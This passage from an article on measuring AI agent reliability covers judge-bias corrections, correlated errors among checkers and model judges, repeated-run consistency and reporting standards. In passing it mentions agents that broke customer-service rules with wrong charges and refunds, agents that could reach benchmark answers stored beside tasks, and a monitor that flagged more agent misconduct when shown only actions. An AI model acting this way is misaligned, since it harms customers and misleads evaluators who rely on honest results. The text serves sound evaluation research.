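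The correction is more useful when the graded sample is old. If next month's pass rate is 65% and the check behaves as before, the estimate becomes 50% without any new grading. A change in the mix of right and wrong work can bias the other methods, but Lee and colleagues show that this correction stays valid as long as *c* and *m* stay the same.

### Rates borrowed from another agent

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail when those rates change. Two language-model judges graded exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimates of this lead from one of the judges, Mistral Large.

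| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared rates increased the error, and the resulting interval still excluded the true value. The judge's value of *c* − *m* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated the lead. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting *c* − *m* for each model and weakening the claim when that value is small. A team that replaces its agent's model should likewise grade a new sample before comparing the old and new dashboards.

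Model judges can also be too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges with expert labels on 292 runs by web agents, 32% of which had succeeded. When the ordinary language-model judges passed a run, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. A judge that passed half of the successful runs, and was right in 80% of its passes, would give an estimated success rate of 20% instead of 32%.

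These judges reliably noticed needless repetition but did poorly at detecting unintended side effects, although the runs contained only 19 such side effects. One graded sample therefore doesn't establish how well a judge detects every kind of failure.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

Adding a second checker lowers the miss rate less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If two checkers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same 16% of errors. If the second misses three quarters of the errors the first missed, that figure is 30%. In the running example, requiring candidates to pass both checkers would let through 112 of the 700 wrong candidates in the first case and 210 in the second. If the checkers' false alarms are independent, pass reliability rises from 49% to 68% in the first case and to 54% in the second.

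Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides each output, on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, written separately by students at two universities. Each program ran on one million random inputs, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But shared failures were far more common than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight programs failed together.

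*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents. Of 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different companies' models.

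Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three, voting, failed on 131. But one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two programs in its group could outvote it. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct an error that most of the voters share.

Language models share errors on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Two leading models from different companies may therefore be less independent as checkers than they seem.

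Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this overlap as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, then

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Human annotators also disagreed on some of the items, so a shared "error" may sometimes be a defensible reading.

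A panel of judges can still be worth using when its members make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for online products. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single combination. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, though part of that must come from events that surprise any forecaster.

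A second checker is more likely to catch different errors if it also uses different evidence, for instance by querying the database when the first checker only reads the trajectory. The builder can test whether this works by counting how many of the 280 wrong runs in the graded sample pass both checks.

### Success on average and success every time

Even a correct success rate doesn't show whether an agent can reliably repeat a task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each task will succeed in all eight of eight independent runs only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). An average of 90% over many tasks could also come from an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Only repeated runs of each task can distinguish the two agents. Users of the first need every result checked, while users of the second could avoid giving it the type of task it fails.

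Researchers measure reliability with pass@*k*, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in *k* runs, and pass^*k*, the share on which it succeeds every time. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports both for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, run three times in Claude Code on planning and optimisation problems.

| Difficulty | Average success in one run | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
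|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32 tasks) | 40% | 56% | 22% |
| Medium (41 tasks) | 28% | 44% | 15% |
| Hard (34 tasks) | 14% | 32% | 3% |

A stable overall score can hide this variation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test points. Its quality score averaged 67 out of 100 with a standard deviation below 1, but half of the test points passed in some runs and failed in others. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations tested finished their task in some runs but not in others. A success rate that leaves out unfinished runs would hide this.

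Variation between runs also makes small improvements hard to confirm. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that confirming a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and a one-point gain about 36.

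### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They divide reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in total.

| Part | Measures | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Five runs of the same task |
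| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Success with and without the change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence and the outcome |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | The trajectory and a list of constraints |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2*q* − 1)² across tasks, where *q* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in half. An agent that fails every run therefore scores 1, so the measure is informative only alongside the success rate.

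Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports results for 15 models on 165 general research tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. One agent with an 80% success rate scores 0.85, which means that over five runs per task, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 16% to 23% of tasks. The least accurate agent succeeds 17% of the time but scores 0.80, higher than an agent that succeeds 67% of the time.

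Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. They recovered well from simulated tool faults, but rewording the instructions lowered the success of several models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In customer service, newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid progress in accuracy. In Princeton's table, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast comes from the scale, since even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness and has little room to improve. The overall score excludes safety because an average would hide rare but severe failures. The evidence that consistency remains a problem is stronger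 than the evidence about how fast the overall score is rising. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

### When models grade the research

Much of what researchers know about agents' errors comes from other models' judgments. Claude annotated the failures in which agents ignored evidence, three models labelled the checks in the terminal-agent study, and GPT-4o judged the safety violations for Rabanser and colleagues. If a grader misses the same errors as the agent, the study will overstate how well the agent's checks work.

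In the running example, suppose a model grades all 1,000 candidates and marks every correct one as correct, but also marks 40% of the wrong ones as correct.

| Grader | Apparent detection rate | Apparent pass reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60% | 49% |
| Misses 40% of errors, independently of the check | 60% | 69% |
| Misses 40% of errors, including three quarters of those the check missed | 83% | 87% |

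In the last row, the grader accepts 210 of the 280 wrong candidates that the check passed. Those errors go uncounted, so a weak check appears strong. Kim and colleagues found bias in the same direction in practice. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as that model.

Mechanical measures, where available, avoid this problem because they don't rely on a model's interpretation. A program can compare a database with the expected result, as in ThinkingBox, or count the files that reached the agent. Such a measure may still test the wrong thing.

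For other judgments, people should grade a sample without seeing the model's verdicts. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts independently labelled 100 trajectories this way. They received the same instructions and records as the judge, so comparing their labels with its verdicts measures how well the judge applied its instructions. This comparison can't reveal errors missing from the records, so auditors should also inspect the actual outcome of some runs. Hiding the agent's explanations can also help, since a monitor described earlier flagged far more misconduct when it saw only the actions.

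A judge's overall rate of agreement with people reveals little about how many errors it misses. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 89% of 128 runs by a phone agent, but the disagreements could be mostly missed errors or mostly false alarms. Pairs of human annotators had a similar agreement rate, 88.4%, in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), so human labels need a procedure for settling disputes too. Agreement also depends on the question. In *EVIDENT* (2026), judges and people rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task, but disagreed more often about whether its evidence supported the result. Judges can also disagree with themselves. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 make the same comparisons three times, and all three verdicts matched in 76.3% of cases.

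Outsiders can use published records to find mistakes that the researchers missed. Four readers independently told the Princeton group that its formula for outcome consistency was wrong. In the preprint, every task with mixed results scored zero, whether the agent had succeeded in three or four of five runs. The group then audited its harness and found that agents could reach GAIA's answers, for instance in a file stored beside the task or on public websites. Both mistakes had affected published scores, and a table of averages would not have shown either one.

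### What a reliability claim should report

A claim about an agent should specify the model, harness and tasks, and be based on every run the agent started, including crashes. It should also report at least the figures below. The middle column uses the graded sample of 400 runs, with approximate 95% margins.

| Figure | Running example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of the agent's own check | 55% of 10,000 runs | Shows what the dashboard measures |
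| Success rate by an external evaluator | 30% ± 4.5 points | Gives the actual reliability |
| Detection rate | 60% ± 6 points | Shows how many errors the check catches |
| False-alarm rate | 10% ± 5 points | Shows how much good work the check sends back |
| Pass reliability | 49% ± 7 points | Shows how far to trust a pass |
| Errors missed by both checkers, if there are two | 30% ± 5 points | Shows what the second checker adds |
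| Tasks on which every one of *k* runs succeeds | Unknown: one run per task | Separates consistency from average success |
| Violations and lasting side effects, by severity | Unknown: needs its own grading | Shows harm that a success rate leaves out |

Anyone reporting a reliability estimate should also state who or what graded the sample, whether the graders could see the check's verdict, and where others can inspect the trajectories. If a model did the grading, they should also report the model's own detection and false-alarm rates, measured against blind human labels.
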